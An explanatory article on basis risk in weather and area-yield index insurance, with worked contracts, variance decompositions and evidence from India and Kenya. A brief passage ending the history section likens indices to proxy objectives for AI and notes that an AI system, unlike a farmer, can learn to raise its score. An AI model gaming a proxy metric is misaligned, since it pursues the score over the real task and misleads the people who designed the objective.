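# Basis risk in index insurance, and what it teaches about proxy objectives for AI

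## What is index insurance, and what is basis risk?

Index insurance pays out according to a measurement (the index), such as the rainfall at a named weather station, regardless of what the insured person lost. Most buyers are farmers in developing countries, though governments and lenders buy it too. A field can fail in a season when the rain gauge shows nothing unusual, so the payout can differ from the loss. Economists call the risk of such a difference basis risk, and Carter, de Janvry and colleagues (2014), in *Index-based weather insurance for developing countries*, name it as the main drawback of index insurance.

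Farmers have good reason to want insurance. *Patterns of Rainfall Insurance Participation in Rural India* (Giné, Townsend and Vickery, 2007) analyses a 2004 household survey in which 88 percent of respondents in two dry southern districts ranked drought as their most important risk. Drought also hits neighbours at the same time, so they are less able to offer the loans and gifts that would carry a family through an illness. Farmers without insurance give up income to protect themselves in advance. Carter and colleagues cite research from Tanzania in which poorer farmers grew more sweet potatoes, a safe crop with low returns, and lost as much as a quarter of their average earnings as a result.

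### Why insurers seldom cover each farm's own loss

Ordinary insurance, known as indemnity insurance, repays a loss after the insurer has checked it. This works on farms for hail and fire, because both are rare and an inspector can easily tell hail damage from neglect. But according to Smith and Watts, in *Index Based Agricultural Insurance in Developing Countries*, no private insurer has ever successfully offered cover against every cause of a poor harvest on a purely commercial basis.

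Part of the problem is the cost of inspection. An insurer has to write a contract for each of thousands of scattered smallholders and visit the farm for every claim. The Indian rainfall policies that Giné and colleagues studied sold for $3 to $5 each, and a single field visit could easily cost more than that.

Another problem is moral hazard, where insured people take less care because the insurer bears the loss. A farmer with full cover has less reason to weed or buy pesticide, and from a distance the insurer cannot tell neglect from bad luck. Some farmers will also report losses that never happened.

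Adverse selection is the tendency of the people most at risk to buy the most insurance. Farmers know their land better than any insurer. If the price reflects the average risk, the owner of a flood-prone field gets a bargain, while the owner of a safe field would overpay, so stays out. Claims then exceed premiums. The insurer raises the price, the safest of the remaining customers leave, and the problem gets worse.

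Farm-level insurance in rich countries depends on public subsidies. In 2008 American farmers insured just over 80 percent of the eligible planted area, but they paid only 40 percent of the premium rates the government intended to be fair, and none of the administrative costs. Smith and Watts put the subsidies at almost $6 billion that year. Few developing countries could afford similar support.

An index contract avoids most of these problems. Nobody inspects the field. A farmer who neglects the crop receives the same payout as a careful neighbour, so farmers still have the full incentive to save the harvest. Adverse selection also shrinks, because the insurer can study the same rainfall records as the customer, or better ones.

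Adverse selection persists in index insurance unless the price follows the risk. *Weather Based Crop Insurance in India* (Clarke, Mahul and colleagues, 2012) gives figures for an older Indian scheme that paid on area yields and did not vary its price with risk. Between 2000 and 2008, farmers who had to join because they had taken a loan received claims worth 300 percent of their premiums. Farmers who joined by choice received 640 percent, because they bought when the cover was worth most.

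### A rainfall contract with numbers

Take an invented contract for one acre of groundnuts. The insurer names a weather station in the market town, 12 kilometres from the farm, and a period from 1 July to 31 August. It sets a trigger (also called the strike) of 200 millimetres: payments begin when the station records less rain than that. For every missing millimetre the farmer receives 20 rupees, up to a cap of 2,000 rupees, which the payout reaches at 100 millimetres. With R for the rainfall at the station, the payout schedule is:

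payout = min(2,000, 20 × max(0, 200 − R))

To price the contract, the insurer applies the payout schedule to thirty years of rainfall records from the station. Suppose 24 of those years had at least 200 millimetres and would have triggered no payout. Three years had 170 millimetres (a payout of 600 rupees each), two had 145 (1,100 each), and one had 80 (the full 2,000). The total is 6,000 rupees, so the expected payout is 200 rupees a year.

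A premium of 200 rupees would be actuarially fair, meaning that over many years the farmer would on average get back what he or she paid. Insurers charge more. Smith and Watts write the premium as P = (1 + f + l)A, where A is the expected payout, f is a margin for error in estimating it, and l covers administration and a return on capital. They put f at about 10 to 15 percent and expect l to be at least 25 percent even on index products, compared with 40 to 45 percent for car insurance in developed countries. If f is 10 percent and l is 40 percent, the groundnut farmer pays 300 rupees. The premium multiple, or the premium divided by the expected payout, is 1.5.

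Real multiples have been both higher and lower. *Innovations in insuring the poor* reports that expected payouts on early rainfall policies in southern India were only around 30 percent of premiums, a multiple of about 3.3. For American car and home insurance, the range is 65 to 76 percent, or a multiple of roughly 1.3 to 1.5. Subsidies lower the multiple for farmers. Clarke and colleagues found that under India's public weather scheme between 2007 and 2010, insurers paid out an average of 65 percent of the full premium, which was about 130 percent of the part that farmers paid. Four seasons are too few to settle the long-run figure, but they show that the multiple depends heavily on whether the premium includes the subsidy.

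Now follow the invented contract through four seasons. A full harvest on the acre is worth 6,000 rupees.

| Season | Rain at the station | What happened on the farm | Loss (Rs) | Payout (Rs) | Income after premium (Rs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payout | 230 mm | Good rain, full harvest | 0 | 0 | 5,700 |
| Loss and payout | 120 mm | Drought across the district | 1,800 | 1,600 | 5,500 |
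| Loss, no payout | 210 mm | Storms reached the town and missed the farm | 2,500 | 0 | 3,200 |
| Payout, no loss | 150 mm | A late storm reached the farm and missed the town | 0 | 1,000 | 6,700 |

In the first two seasons, the insurance works as intended. The drought costs the farmer 1,800 rupees and the contract returns 1,600, so the farmer's income barely changes.

The third season is a case of downside basis risk: a loss occurs and the index pays nothing or too little. Statisticians would call it a false negative. The farmer ends with 3,200 rupees, which is 300 less than with no insurance at all, because the premium has gone and nothing has come back. (Strictly, the drought season contains a little downside basis risk too, since the payout fell 200 rupees short.)

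The fourth season shows upside basis risk, or a false positive, where the index triggers a payout without a matching loss. The farmer welcomes the money, but it comes in a year when the family did not need it, and the insurer has to recover it through everyone's premiums.

Contracts on the market have the same parts, often repeated for each stage of the crop's growth. Giné and colleagues describe one that covered castor in Narayanpet, in southern India, during the 2004 monsoon. It cost 200 rupees an acre and divided the season into three phases. In the first phase, only 12 millimetres of rain fell. This was below the lower threshold of 60, which marked probable crop failure, so the policy paid a lump sum of 1,500 rupees. In the second phase, 84 millimetres fell against a trigger of 100, and the policy paid 15 rupees for each of the 16 missing millimetres, or 240 rupees. It paid nothing for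 the third phase because enough rain fell. Policyholders received a total of 1,740 rupees per policy, regardless of how their castor had grown.

### Three kinds of index

The Narayanpet policy is based on weather-station data. Rainfall totals are the most familiar index of this kind, but insurers have also sold contracts on temperature, humidity and the length of dry spells. One Indian product measured the longest run of days with less than 2.5 millimetres of rain and paid 750 rupees if the run reached 17 days, rising to 2,000 rupees at 30. Station data are cheap and quick to collect, and many stations have long records, but the data don't capture crop losses from causes other than weather.

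An area-yield index measures the harvest itself, averaged over a district or village. Officials cut and weigh the crop on sample plots, and every insured farmer in the area receives a payout if the average falls below the trigger. Smith and Watts give the example of a Peruvian valley where cotton yields 400 kilograms a hectare in a normal year. A farmer who insures 90 percent of that has a trigger of 360. If the valley average drops to 300 and cotton is valued at $2 a kilogram, the farmer collects $120 a hectare, even if his or her own field did well. Pests and disease lower the average just as drought does, so the contract covers them without having to list them. But the index requires a reliable yield history for small areas, which many of the poorest countries lack, and building one solely for insurance is expensive.

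Satellite indices use images of vegetation, usually to calculate the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI), which measures how green the land looks from above. NDVI doesn't require a rain gauge or a harvest team, so it is attractive for pasture, where there is no harvest to weigh. American insurers have offered satellite-based cover for forage. An aid programme in Kenya, Ethiopia and Mali used an index that combined greenness with rainfall.

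### From a plan for Mysore to national schemes

The idea dates back to at least 1920, when J. S. Chakravarti, an official in the princely state of Mysore in southern India, published a detailed plan for rainfall insurance, with tables and rules for collecting the data. Famine had struck the region again that year. According to *Claiming crisis* (van de Meerendonk, 2024), Chakravarti spent much of his book denying that such a contract was a bet on the weather, and nobody ever put the plan into practice.

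The case for area-yield insurance came from the United States, where Harold Halcrow argued in a 1940s University of Chicago thesis that the federal crop insurer should offer it, chiefly because insuring individual farms attracted the highest-risk farmers. He concluded that it would stabilize crop growers' incomes better than weather-index insurance, which suited livestock owners worried about their grazing. He also saw that using smaller areas would reduce what economists now call basis risk.

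India adopted area-yield insurance on a national scale. It had run a public crop insurance scheme since 1985, and the version it launched in 1999 based payouts on measured area yields. Farmers in participating states who borrowed from formal lenders had to join. Payouts took a long time to arrive, however, and most farmers stayed uninsured.

That left an opening for rainfall contracts, which an insurer can settle as soon as the gauge readings are in. In 2003 the insurer ICICI Lombard and the microfinance institution BASIX, with technical help from the World Bank, launched the first weather insurance for farmers in the developing world, selling it to 148 farmers in two villages. Other insurers followed, and by the 2006–07 season about 182,000 Indian farmers held such policies. But in one three-year study, only 28 percent of buyers bought cover in more than one year.

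In 2007 the Indian government started a subsidised weather insurance scheme. Most of the farmers in it had to join because they had taken crop loans. By 2010–11 the scheme covered more than 9 million people, with a total sum insured of $3.17 billion. Clarke and colleagues attribute this growth largely to compulsion and subsidy, so the enrolment figure is poor evidence that farmers liked the product.

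Elsewhere, most schemes in those years were small pilots. Carter and colleagues counted about 15 developing countries with schemes for individuals, and the schemes they list outside India and Brazil reached between 200 and 5,000 people each. About 20 other countries had contracts at the level of institutions or governments. Mexico's government bought drought cover that reached about 800,000 beneficiaries.

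India's current scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (Prime Minister's Crop Insurance Scheme), began in 2016 and returned to area yields for its main cover. It adds farm-level assessment for local disasters such as hail and landslides, so it is a hybrid of index and indemnity insurance. Farmers pay at most 2 percent of the sum insured for monsoon food crops, and central and state governments pay the rest of the premium. The Press Information Bureau's *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (2026) reports that by 27 August 2026 the scheme had insured 24.1 million farmers on 27.8 million hectares for that year's monsoon season. A separate weather-index scheme, used mainly for fruit, vegetables and plantation crops, had 2.6 million applications. Insurers expect claims to exceed premiums for the season after long dry spells, uneven rain and cyclones, according to Business Standard's *Crop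 insurance claims set for multi-year high as weather losses mount* (2026).

The World Food Programme is among the larger sponsors outside India. It reported through allAfrica (2026) that in 2025 its disaster-risk programmes, which include index insurance and other kinds of finance, provided $380 million of protection to more than 4.9 million people in 44 countries.

The Indian government describes the weather readings in its smaller scheme as a "proxy" for crop damage, and the word fits all of these contracts. The farmer's loss is the target outcome, and insurers use the index in its place because the loss itself costs too much to observe. People who design objectives for AI systems often do something similar when they train a system on a score that stands in for the quality of its work. Crop insurance gives them a long record of research comparing the index with actual losses. Unlike a farmer,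 who cannot change the rainfall, an AI system can learn to raise its score.

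## Where does the gap between index and loss come from?

In the third season of the invented groundnut contract, storms reached the weather station and missed the farm. A rain gauge in the farmer's field would have prevented that error. But the farmer could still lose the crop to caterpillars, or sow so late that the contract's two months covered the wrong part of the season. An insurer can fix some of these problems with a better index, but others remain however good the index is.

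### Splitting the error in two

Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2014), in *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance*, set out the arithmetic for separating what a better index could fix from what it couldn't. They studied insurance for herders, so a loss in their work is the share of a household's animals that died in a season, and the index is a prediction of that share. Write L for the household's loss, I for the index and A for the covariate loss, which is the average loss in the area. The basis error is the household's loss minus the index, and it has two parts:

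L − I = (A − I) + (L − A)

The first bracket is the design error, which is how far the index fell short of the area's average loss. The second is the idiosyncratic loss, which is how much the household's loss exceeded that average. A perfect index would reduce the design error to zero in every season but leave the idiosyncratic loss unchanged, because every household in the area receives the same payout per insured animal.

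A household holds insurance for many seasons, so the researchers calculate the variance of each part over time. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and economists often use it to measure risk.

Var(L − I) = Var(A − I) + Var(L − A) + 2 Cov(A − I, L − A)

The left-hand side of the equation is basis risk, and the right-hand side contains design risk, idiosyncratic risk and a covariance term. The covariance is positive when the index tends to fall short in the seasons when the household does worse than its neighbours.

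This example follows an invented household over four seasons. All figures are percentages of the herd, and for simplicity the contract pays the full value of the index.

| Season | Area's average loss (A) | Household's loss (L) | Index (I) | Design error (A − I) | Idiosyncratic loss (L − A) | Basis error (L − I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 14 | −4 | −5 | −9 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
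| 3 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 | 26 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The design risk is 8, the idiosyncratic risk is 25 and the covariance is 10. The covariance counts twice, so the basis risk is 8 + 25 + 2 × 10 = 53. Without insurance, the variance of the household's losses would be 125, so the contract removes more than half of it. Over a third of the remaining variance comes from the covariance term, because in season 4 the index understated the area's loss when this household was also doing worse than its neighbours.

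The same basis risk can be written another way:

Var(L − I) = Var(L) + Var(I) − 2 Cov(L, I)

The index adds its own variance to the variance of the household's income and subtracts twice its covariance with the losses, so it reduces risk only if its variance is less than twice that covariance. For the household in the table, the index's variance is 68 and twice the covariance is 140, so the index reduces risk. A fixed premium doesn't change this, because it lowers income by the same amount every season.

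Now suppose a second household in the same area loses 15, 25, 25 and 15 percent of its herd. It has the same average loss as the first household and the same index. But its losses have a variance of only 25, and their covariance with the index is zero. Full insurance would raise the variance from 25 to 93. This is why Jensen and colleagues warn that an index policy can be a gamble for some of the people who buy it, even if it protects others. (Variance also counts a windfall as risk, a weakness that measures confined to bad seasons avoid.)

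### Distance, timing and crop

Index Insurance Forum's *What is basis risk?* repeats a common rule of thumb that basis risk grows with the distance between the instrument and the field. Economists call this mismatch spatial basis risk. Guo and Li (2023), in *Kriging Methods for Modelling Spatial Basis Risk in Weather Index Insurances*, point out that it is a particular concern in developing countries, where weather stations are sparse. An insurer can estimate the weather at a farm from the stations around it, but methods that work for temperature may not work as well for rain. This is because a station records little or no rain on most days and a great deal on a few, while temperatures cluster much more evenly around their average.

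*Quantifying spatial basis risk for weather index insurance* (Norton, Turvey and Osgood, 2013) tested how much geography matters by comparing the payouts that contracts at nearby locations would have produced. Distance and differences in altitude, latitude and longitude predicted payouts poorly. The best predictor of a payout at one location was the payout at a nearby one. Still, distance did widen the discrepancies for rainfall contracts, and altitude had a persistent effect on heat risk.

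Administrative boundaries are also a poor guide to which farms can share an index. According to *Weather Indices for Designing Micro-Insurance Products for Small-Holder Farmers in the Tropics*, a feasibility study in Nicaragua found at least one weather station in every department whose records differed markedly from the others. A single index for each department would have misrepresented the farms around that station.

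Even where stations are plentiful, the choice of rainfall data can affect who gets paid. The United States government runs a rainfall insurance programme for pasture that averages rain over grid squares about 28 kilometres wide. Benami, Ramanujan and Cecil (2025), in *Rain check*, recalculated its payouts in Texas for 2012 to 2023 with a dataset five times finer. This changed whether the insurance would pay out in 13 percent of cases. Grid size may not explain all of that difference, since the programme's data come from rain gauges and the finer data rely heavily on satellite readings of cloud. The comparison also doesn't show which dataset tracks losses better. For evidence on losses, Benami and colleagues cite earlier research on three university ranches in Nebraska and Kansas, where the programme would have left 26 to 43 percent of forage losses unpaid.

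Timing is another source of error. A crop needs water most at particular stages of growth, such as flowering, and the timing of those stages varies by year and place. Dalhaus, Musshoff and Finger (2018), in *Phenology Information Contributes to Reduce Temporal Basis Risk*, argue that existing weather contracts did not capture the critical stages adequately. If the rains start late and the groundnut farmer sows three weeks behind schedule, the index still counts in full any good rain that fell in early July, before the seed was in the ground, but it misses a dry spell in September, when the contract has ended and the plants may still be filling their pods.

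A trigger also suits some crops and soils better than others. Insurers in southern India designed their early policies for castor and groundnut, so Giné and colleagues used the share of a household's land planted with those crops as a rough measure of how well the policy fitted. In *Modelling decision making under risks*, Adelesi (2025) simulated small farms in northern Ghana and introduced several kinds of basis risk one by one. Errors in soil depth caused the largest overpayments and underpayments. This is plausible because deep soil stores more water and can keep a crop alive through a dry spell that would kill it in shallow soil.

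The shape of the payout schedule also contributes to the gap. The groundnut contract pays 20 rupees for every missing millimetre, but crop damage is unlikely to rise at a constant rate. The first 20 missing millimetres may do no harm, while another 20 in the middle of a drought may kill the plants. *Pricing Temperature-Index Insurance under Long Memory and Stochastic Time Change* (2026) lists nonlinear damage among the causes of basis risk, along with errors in the weather measurements and imperfect tail dependence, which means that the index and the loss may move together in ordinary years but diverge in extreme ones.

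### Angela's drought policy

Sometimes the index works exactly as the contract promised and a farmer who loses her crop still gets nothing. *How to Measure Whether Index Insurance Provides Reliable Protection* (Morsink, Clarke and Mapfumo, 2016) gives the example of Angela, a maize farmer in northern Ghana. Drought has caused most of her crop losses over the past ten years, so she pays 100 cedi to insure one hectare for 1,000 cedi against a lack of rain. The rain gauge is only 2 kilometres from her field. Once insured, she takes out a loan for high-yielding seed, fertiliser and pesticides, which she might not have done otherwise.

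Early in the season, locusts damage Angela's maize. Just before harvest, heavy rain and flooding destroy what is left on her farm and every other farm in the village. The policy pays nothing because there was no shortage of rain. Angela has lost her crop and her premium, and she still owes the loan.

Whether this counts as basis risk depends on what the insurance is for. Morsink and colleagues use the term "insured peril basis risk" for the gap between payouts and the losses caused by the perils named in the contract. They ask whether the policy pays when a customer who understands the basic idea but hasn't studied the small print could reasonably expect it to. Angela knew she was buying drought cover, so her case doesn't count by this measure. A drought that scorched her field while the gauge recorded normal rain would have counted.

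"Production smoothing basis risk" is the gap between payouts and production losses from any cause. By this measure, Angela suffered the worst possible outcome. An insurer concerned with its legal obligations will tend to focus on the insured peril, but a donor who subsidises the policy to reduce poverty should also care about production. Morsink and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to sell drought cover where floods cause most losses, just because a drought contract is easier to design and cheaper to sell.

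Angela's case also shows how broad the category of design error is. The flood ruined the whole village, so the average loss was total while the index was zero. Jensen and colleagues' arithmetic counts the entire gap as design error, even though the gauge measured the rain correctly. If the flood had reached only Angela's field, nearly all of the gap would have been idiosyncratic loss.

Angela has savings and plans to renew the policy because she still thinks drought is her main danger. Her neighbour Astrid has the same debt but no savings, and probably won't be able to afford the premium next year.

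### A near-ideal test in northern Kenya

An insurer can sell index insurance for years without learning how large the gap is, because it can price a contract from weather records alone and has little financial reason to collect data on individual losses. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014, they found no study of an index product in a developing country that estimated basis risk for individual households.

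Index Based Livestock Insurance went on sale in January 2010 in Marsabit, a drought-prone district of northern Kenya where most households live mainly from their animals. Its index came from satellite readings of vegetation greenness (NDVI). The designers used regression on historical records of herd losses to find a formula that predicted the death rate from earlier greenness readings. Regression picks the formula with the smallest squared errors, so the method was meant to make basis risk as small as possible from the start.

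When the predicted death rate rose above 15 percent, the policy paid the excess. A prediction of 25 percent produced a payout worth 10 percent of the insured herd. The index and the losses were both shares of a herd, so the researchers could subtract one from the other directly. Marsabit also looked well suited to an index because its herders suffer severe shared droughts. Drought accounted for 47 percent of the animal deaths that households reported, more than any other cause. Jensen and colleagues considered the product close to a best case for index insurance in poor countries.

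They used a survey that visited households in four areas of the district once a year from 2009 to 2012. The survey produced complete records for 736 households over eight half-year insurance seasons. For each household, they calculated what would have happened if it had insured its whole herd every season, whether or not it had actually bought a policy.

The index did reasonably well in the large shared disasters. The average death rate was above 15 percent in ten of the 32 area-seasons (four areas over eight seasons). Cover reduced the shared risk in those ten by about 63 percent on average, but the index stayed below the trigger in four of them. It also rose above the trigger in eight area-seasons when the average loss had not. The 63 percent is a rough figure because it comes from only ten area-seasons.

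Individual households benefited much less. The researchers measured a household's risk from severe losses by squaring the amount by which its losses exceeded 15 percent, then averaging over the seasons. With full insurance, households kept about 69 percent of that risk. Both headline figures also appear in the later journal version, *Index insurance quality and basis risk* (2016).

The gap arises mainly because most severe losses were not shared across the area. Large area-wide losses made up only about 20 percent of the average household's severe-loss risk. In almost half of the cases where a household lost more than 15 percent of its animals in a season, the area's average loss was below that level, so even an index that measured the area's average perfectly would have paid nothing. Design errors accounted for less than a tenth of the severe-loss risk that remained after insurance.

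(Insurance removed 31 percent of the severe-loss risk, which is more than the 20 percent that came from large shared losses. Some of the index's false alarms had a useful side effect: the area as a whole was doing well enough, but the money also reached households that happened to be losing many animals.)

Jensen and colleagues examined which households suffered the idiosyncratic losses. The losses were larger for households with more dependents and for those that earned less of their income from livestock, perhaps because they had less time to look after the animals. But household characteristics and location together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in these losses from season to season. The rest looked close to random, so it is hard for an insurer to identify in advance the households that an index would serve badly.

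The proportion of risk that was shared varied by locality. Shared losses made up more than 40 percent of the total variance in four of the 16 localities surveyed, and less than 15 percent in five. Smaller index areas would capture more of the shared risk, but in those five localities even a perfect local index would leave most of the risk uncovered.

### Higher variance, fewer disasters

The researchers also measured how much outcomes varied at the commercial, unsubsidised premium. They took the share of the herd that survived each season, subtracted the premium and added any payout. Insurance slightly increased risk by the usual measure, raising the variance of this figure by 4.7 percent on average.

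The higher variance came from payouts that didn't match losses. The high price didn't contribute, since a fixed premium lowers every outcome equally. In some seasons a household received more than it had lost and ended up with the equivalent of more than its starting herd. The variance fell for only 36 percent of households. For the other 64 percent, the payouts failed the condition described earlier because their variance was at least twice their covariance with the household's losses.

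Insurance looks better when judged by skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of outcomes is. A negative value means a long tail of very bad results. Insurance moved skewness from −1.19 to −0.65, a 45 percent improvement, and 82 percent of households saw some improvement. Outcomes became more spread out mainly because good seasons sometimes got better, while the very bad ones became less dominant. A herder who fears losing everything might reasonably accept a wider spread in exchange for a smaller risk of very bad seasons.

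In 16 of the 5,888 household seasons, an insured household lost nearly all its animals, received little or no payout and still had to pay the premium, so it finished below zero. The finding that households kept 69 percent of their severe-loss risk doesn't account for the premium. Once the researchers included the commercial premium, the average severe-loss risk was no longer statistically different from the risk without insurance.

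### Who dropped out of the sample

The 736 households were not quite typical. The survey began with 924, of which 92 missed at least one round. The researchers then removed another 96 that had no animals at some point, because a household without animals has no livestock death rate. Those 96 had started with much smaller herds, equivalent to about 4 camels each in 2009, compared with about 20 for the households that stayed in the study.

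Some of the missing households may have left because their herds died. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the data therefore probably underrepresent severe shocks and may understate average losses. The effect on the comparison between shared and idiosyncratic losses is harder to judge, because it depends on how the missing herds were lost. The study understates how much of the risk an index could cover if the cause was drought, but overstates it if the cause was disease or theft on a single homestead. The study period also had an unusual number of severe droughts, which may bias the results in the opposite direction from the missing shocks.

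### When the index is the larger problem

Design errors were a small part of the remaining risk in Marsabit, but they can be a larger part elsewhere. Stigler and Lobell (2021), in *Optimal index insurance and basis risk decomposition*, studied maize across Kenya using satellite estimates of yields from 2016 to 2019. They sampled 200 small plots in each of 798 wards, the country's smallest administrative units, and calculated how much of the variation in a plot's yield the best possible index for its ward could explain. The average was 52 percent, so no index at that scale could explain the other 48 percent. The same calculation for maize in American counties leaves only about 25 percent unexplained, although a county is about 17 times the size of a ward.

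Stigler and Lobell's best possible index is the first principal component of the yields, a weighted combination that gives more influence to plots that move with the rest. Jensen and colleagues treat the average loss as ideal, but Stigler and Lobell object that an index built from a random handful of plots can sometimes beat the full average. They disagree because they use different measures. The average minimizes the variance of loss minus index, whereas Stigler and Lobell measure how well the index explains each plot's yield, and allow one plot to respond more strongly than another. In practice the choice made little difference, and the ward average explained 51 percent of the variation in plot yields.

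Simple weather and greenness indices did far worse, with rainfall, temperature, soil moisture and NDVI each explaining only about 11 percent of the variation. Of the 89 percent that each left unexplained, 41 points were design risk, which a better index could in principle remove. That is nearly half, compared with less than a tenth in Marsabit, though the Marsabit figure covers only severe losses.

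The maize figures are uncertain. Stigler and Lobell used plain averages over the growing season, and a more careful weather index would probably do better. Their yields were also estimates, which correlated at only 0.39 with harvests that field staff had cut and weighed. Four years is a very short record. With so few observations, the best index would explain at least a third of the variation even if the yields were pure noise, so the 52 percent may make index insurance look better than it is.

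## How should the gap be measured?

Stigler and Lobell judged an index by how much of the variation in yields it could explain. For a single plot, that share is the square of the correlation between the index and the yield. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and summarises how closely two quantities move together. Researchers often use it to describe basis risk, but it is a poor guide to whether a contract protects the farmer.

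### Two contracts with the same correlation

Correlation doesn't measure how much of a loss the payout covers. If a contract paid exactly a tenth of every loss, its payouts would correlate perfectly with losses, but the farmer would still bear nine-tenths of the damage. Maier and Scherer (2025), in *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance*, similarly note that a strong linear relationship doesn't mean that the compensation comes close to the damage, particularly for large claims.

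Correlation also doesn't distinguish between failing to pay for a loss and paying when there is none. Suppose a crop fails completely in 10 of 50 seasons, and two contracts each pay a fixed sum when the index crosses the trigger. Contract A pays in five of the failures and in no other season. Contract B pays in all ten failures and in eight seasons with good harvests. The correlation between payout and loss is 0.67 for both.

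Contract A pays the farmer nothing in half of the disasters. Contract B pays in every disaster, but its premium has to cover 18 payouts, compared with five for A. The better choice depends on the price and on how badly a failed harvest would hurt the farmer, and the correlation doesn't measure either.

Morsink and colleagues reject correlation as a measure of reliability for this reason. They consider downside basis risk much more serious than upside basis risk for a poor family. Another problem is that disasters are rare, so most of the seasons used to calculate any correlation are ones in which nobody needed much help.

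### 2,430 product-years in India

Clarke and colleagues examined all 270 products that insurers sold in one Indian state in one year under the public weather scheme, covering 12 crops in 13 districts. They used weather records for 1999 to 2007 to calculate what each product would have paid, then compared these hypothetical payouts with the average yield of that crop in the subdistrict.

The correlation between payouts and yields was −0.14. It should be negative, since payouts should rise when yields fall, but for a reliable index it would be much closer to −1. For some crops, the correlation was positive.

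Morsink and colleagues sorted the same data into a table. They counted a year as catastrophic if the yield was 30 percent of its average or less, and a payout as significant if it was larger than the unsubsidised premium. Each entry in the table is a single product in a single year, although they describe the entries as farmers.

| | Catastrophic year | Better year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant payout | 75 | 1,481 | 1,556 |
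| Significant payout | 73 | 801 | 874 |
| Total | 148 | 2,282 | 2,430 |

The product would have paid nothing or less than the premium in 75 of the 148 catastrophic years (51 percent). It would have made a significant payout in 801 of the 2,282 better years (35 percent). Significant payouts would therefore have been more common in catastrophic years, but not by much (49 percent against 35).

The table shows that a payout is weak evidence about the harvest. Of the 2,430 product-years, 148 (6.1 percent) were catastrophic. Of the 874 with a significant payout, 73 (8.4 percent) were catastrophic, so knowing only that a product paid out should raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe by about 2 percentage points.

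The products made significant payouts in 36 percent of all product-years. If a lottery had assigned the same number of payouts at random, about 53 would have fallen in catastrophic years. With the weather indices, 73 did, about 20 more than expected by chance.

The column of better years includes any yield above 30 percent of average, so it counts even a farmer who lost 60 percent of the crop. Some of the 801 payouts surely went to places with serious losses. But Clarke and colleagues also estimated that the products had a 45 percent chance of paying something when the yield was twice its average. The average payment in those years was 6 percent of the sum insured, compared with 12 percent when the crop failed completely.

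The sample also has fewer independent observations than its 2,430 product-years, which all come from nine seasons in one state. Neighbouring subdistricts share much of their weather, so one unusual monsoon could affect hundreds of entries.

### Why another method gives 33 percent

Morsink and colleagues call the share of disasters without a payout the probability of catastrophic basis risk:

probability of catastrophic basis risk = P(no payout, given a loss of more than 70 percent)

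The table gives 51 percent, but a statistical method called kernel regression gives 33 percent from the same Indian data. For each level of yield, this method averages the outcomes of product-years with similar yields, giving the closest ones the most weight, and joins the results into a smooth curve. At a yield of 30 percent of average, the curve shows a 67 percent chance of a payment, and so a 33 percent chance of none.

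The two figures differ mainly in what they count as a payment. The smoothed curve counts any payment, even one rupee, while the table counts only payments larger than the premium. If both figures are right, the product paid something in about 18 percent of catastrophic years, but no more than the premium. A farmer who had just lost most of a harvest would probably not think the insurance had worked.

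Smoothing may also account for some of the gap. Clarke and colleagues used a smoothing window of 0.8. If the units are multiples of the average yield, the estimate for a catastrophic year also draws on seasons with ordinary harvests, which tends to understate any real difference between good and bad years.

Anyone who uses this measure has to decide how large a loss counts as catastrophic and how large a payment has to be to count. The 70 percent threshold for losses is only an example, and Morsink and colleagues suggest that a government could set it at the point where families start selling assets or taking children out of school. For payments, if a lender requires the insurance as part of a loan, for example, the payment might count only if it covers both the premium and the interest.

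### What comes back in a disaster

A contract can pay in every catastrophe and still pay too little. Morsink and colleagues therefore propose a measure of the amount as well, the catastrophic performance ratio:

catastrophic performance ratio = average payout in a catastrophic year ÷ full premium

For the Indian products the ratio was 1.01, so a farmer who lost about 70 percent of the crop would, on average, get back the premium plus 1 percent. The invented groundnut contract costs 300 rupees and pays at most 2,000, so its highest possible ratio is 6.7, which it would reach if it paid in full in every catastrophe.

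Morsink and colleagues are inconsistent about the standard for a good contract. In one example they call a ratio of 1.1 low value and a ratio of 6 reliable cover, but elsewhere they describe a perfect contract as one that returns $1 for every $1 of premium. The first standard makes more sense, because a farmer who only recovers the premium gets no help with the lost crop. If the ratio is below 1 at every level of loss, a farmer who worries about catastrophes should not buy the cover.

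Dividing the ratio into two factors helps to explain a low score:

ratio = (average payout in catastrophic years ÷ average payout in all years) × (average payout in all years ÷ full premium)

The first factor shows how well the contract's payouts target disasters. The second is 1 divided by the premium multiple, so it reflects the price. If these 270 products paid out the Indian scheme's average of 65 percent of full premiums, their payouts in catastrophic years were only about one and a half times their average payout. A lower price would have raised the ratio without improving this weak targeting.

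With the subsidy, farmers paid roughly half the full premium, so they could expect about 2 rupees back in a catastrophe for each rupee they paid. That is still little help to a family that has lost most of its harvest. Neither measure accounts for how quickly the payout arrives, and a generous payout has less value if the family has already sold its animals.

### Why reliable measurements are rare

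Data is scarce partly because the records cover so few years. A contract that should pay once in ten years has a 39 percent chance of never paying in nine years of records. In the Indian data there were 148 catastrophes among 270 products, so at least 122 products had none, and nobody could calculate a separate miss rate for them. Waiting for more seasons doesn't solve the problem, because farmers will have changed their crops and methods by the time the record is long enough. Morsink and colleagues recommend pooling many similar products instead. The result describes the whole group, so a very bad product can go unnoticed among better ones.

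Area averages hide individual losses. If half the farms in a subdistrict lose everything and the other half have a normal harvest, the average yield is 50 percent of normal, and the year appears in the table as better than it was for the farmers who lost everything. The figures for individual farmers are therefore probably worse than 51 percent and 1.01. Area averages would be the right measure if neighbours fully shared their losses, but they share only some of them. Morsink and colleagues suggest calculating the measures with both area and farm yields, to show the range between full sharing and none.

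Even the area yields may be inaccurate, because they also decided claims under India's older area-yield scheme. Clarke and colleagues report concerns that some officials understated yields to trigger payments. If so, some of the 75 missed catastrophes may never have happened. Officials had less reason to exaggerate a good harvest, so the evidence that products often paid in good years is stronger. India has since added many weather stations, which may have improved the indices.

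Where there are no yield records, researchers can ask farmers. Morsink and colleagues think farmers can sort the past ten years into good and bad, but don't trust them to remember how many sacks they harvested eight years ago. A farmer may call a mild drought a bad year, which would make the insurance look less reliable than it was. This bias matters less when comparing products, as long as the surveys use the same questions.

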